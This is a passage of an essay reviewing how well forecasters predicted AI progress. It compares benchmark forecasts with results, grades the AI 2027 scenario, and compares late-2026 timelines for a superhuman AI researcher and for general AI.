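Better evidence comes from numerical forecasts with a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks for the next four summers. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

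In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger tournament that compared specialists with superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Result |
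|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score by June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Two companies' models did it in July 2025 |
| Best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3.4 (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
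| Pace of progress in the *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | 100% | About 65%, later revised to about 75% |

The miss on MATH looks even larger when measured in correct answers per wrong answer. Forecasters expected that ratio to double in ten months, and it grew almost 14-fold. They had not expected a score of 52% until June 2025, so models were about three years ahead of the forecast. Steinhardt has said he expected less progress than the forecasters did. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, the one for reliability, which tested how well image classifiers handle pictures altered to fool them.

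Events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one surprise at the Olympiad proves little by itself, but it was one of several. In a follow-up, the Institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmark questions an average chance of about 10%. Experts did better, but their average was still only about 25%.

The 80% time horizons come from a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed, and it showed that almost all the progress the panel expected by December had already happened.

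People who work on AI full time have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat under 20 hours for the same date. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so the forecast allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains Cotra's error and gives a new guess of more than 100 hours.

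The horizon estimate was noisy, so Cotra also looked at the tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A forecaster who cared about reliability would have had much less reason to revise their forecast.

Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would take over AI research completely by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than Cotra did, thought this was a bit high. After the February result, Cotra decided it was about right. With less than a month left in 2026, people at the leading companies still choose the problems and judge the results.

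Forecasts of fast progress can also be checked, and the best-documented one predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of predicted progress takes more than 18 months. Preliminary data in July raised the figure to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately, instead of each category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

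That error is small compared with the sceptics' errors. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027.

### Errors about tests and errors about effects

Scored forecasts of benchmarks have mostly been too low, while well-known forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and roads have mostly been too high. Hinton's remark fits both patterns, since a program beat radiologists on a test within about a year, but programs had not replaced them after nine. The original *AI 2027* predicted progress on measurable quantities about one and a half times as fast as what happened, and by Naam's estimate it overstated the length of real tasks that AI could do by a factor of more than a hundred. The two figures measure different things, but a hundredfold error amounts to more than two years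 of progress even at the recent pace, far more than the benchmark scores alone would suggest.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that developers can raise a benchmark score by any method that works, and many of them try once the benchmark is popular. Real-world effects require a capable model, but also reliability, permission, suitable equipment and people willing to change how they work. Forecasters who consider only the model will usually predict these effects too early.

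The evidence for the pattern is uneven, though. The benchmark forecasts come from contests with fixed questions, while the failed forecasts about jobs and cars are mostly memorable ones, which make poor evidence. The pattern also has at least one large counterexample, since the speed-up of research at Anthropic is a real-world effect that arrived sooner than even very bullish forecasters had expected.

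### Forecasts in late 2026

The most alarming current forecast is based on that speed-up and comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI assistance alone now makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

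They then estimated when AI would reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and they put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

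| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree more than one might expect, but they share their inputs. Most rely on METR's study of Anthropic or on what Anthropic and its staff say about themselves, so a mistake there would change several dates at once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and reports Cotra's view that the debate urgently needs far more, and better, concrete evidence.

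The group's forecasts have also moved a long way in both directions. The 2025 scenario had AI take over programming around the start of 2027. Kokotajlo later put his median for a similar milestone at late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. Forecasts should change with the evidence, but an estimate that has moved by a year or more several times can easily do so again. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the latest change, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

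The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts a much later date. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

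Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of AI that beats the very best experts within 14 months at 35 to 65%. Its milestone requires higher performance than the panel's, but not a low price or agreement among experts. The forecasts differ partly because the panel answered before the summer's models, the mathematics and METR's study of Anthropic. But even in April, an expert who expected existing trends to continue would hardly have chosen 2050, so most of the panel must have expected progress to slow down or to carry over poorly from software to other work.

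The panel's nearer forecasts are similarly cautious and will be tested much sooner. Its median expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its median superforecaster gave even odds for 2028. Going from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the slow pace of METR's original trend, models would reach eight hours around the end of February 2027.
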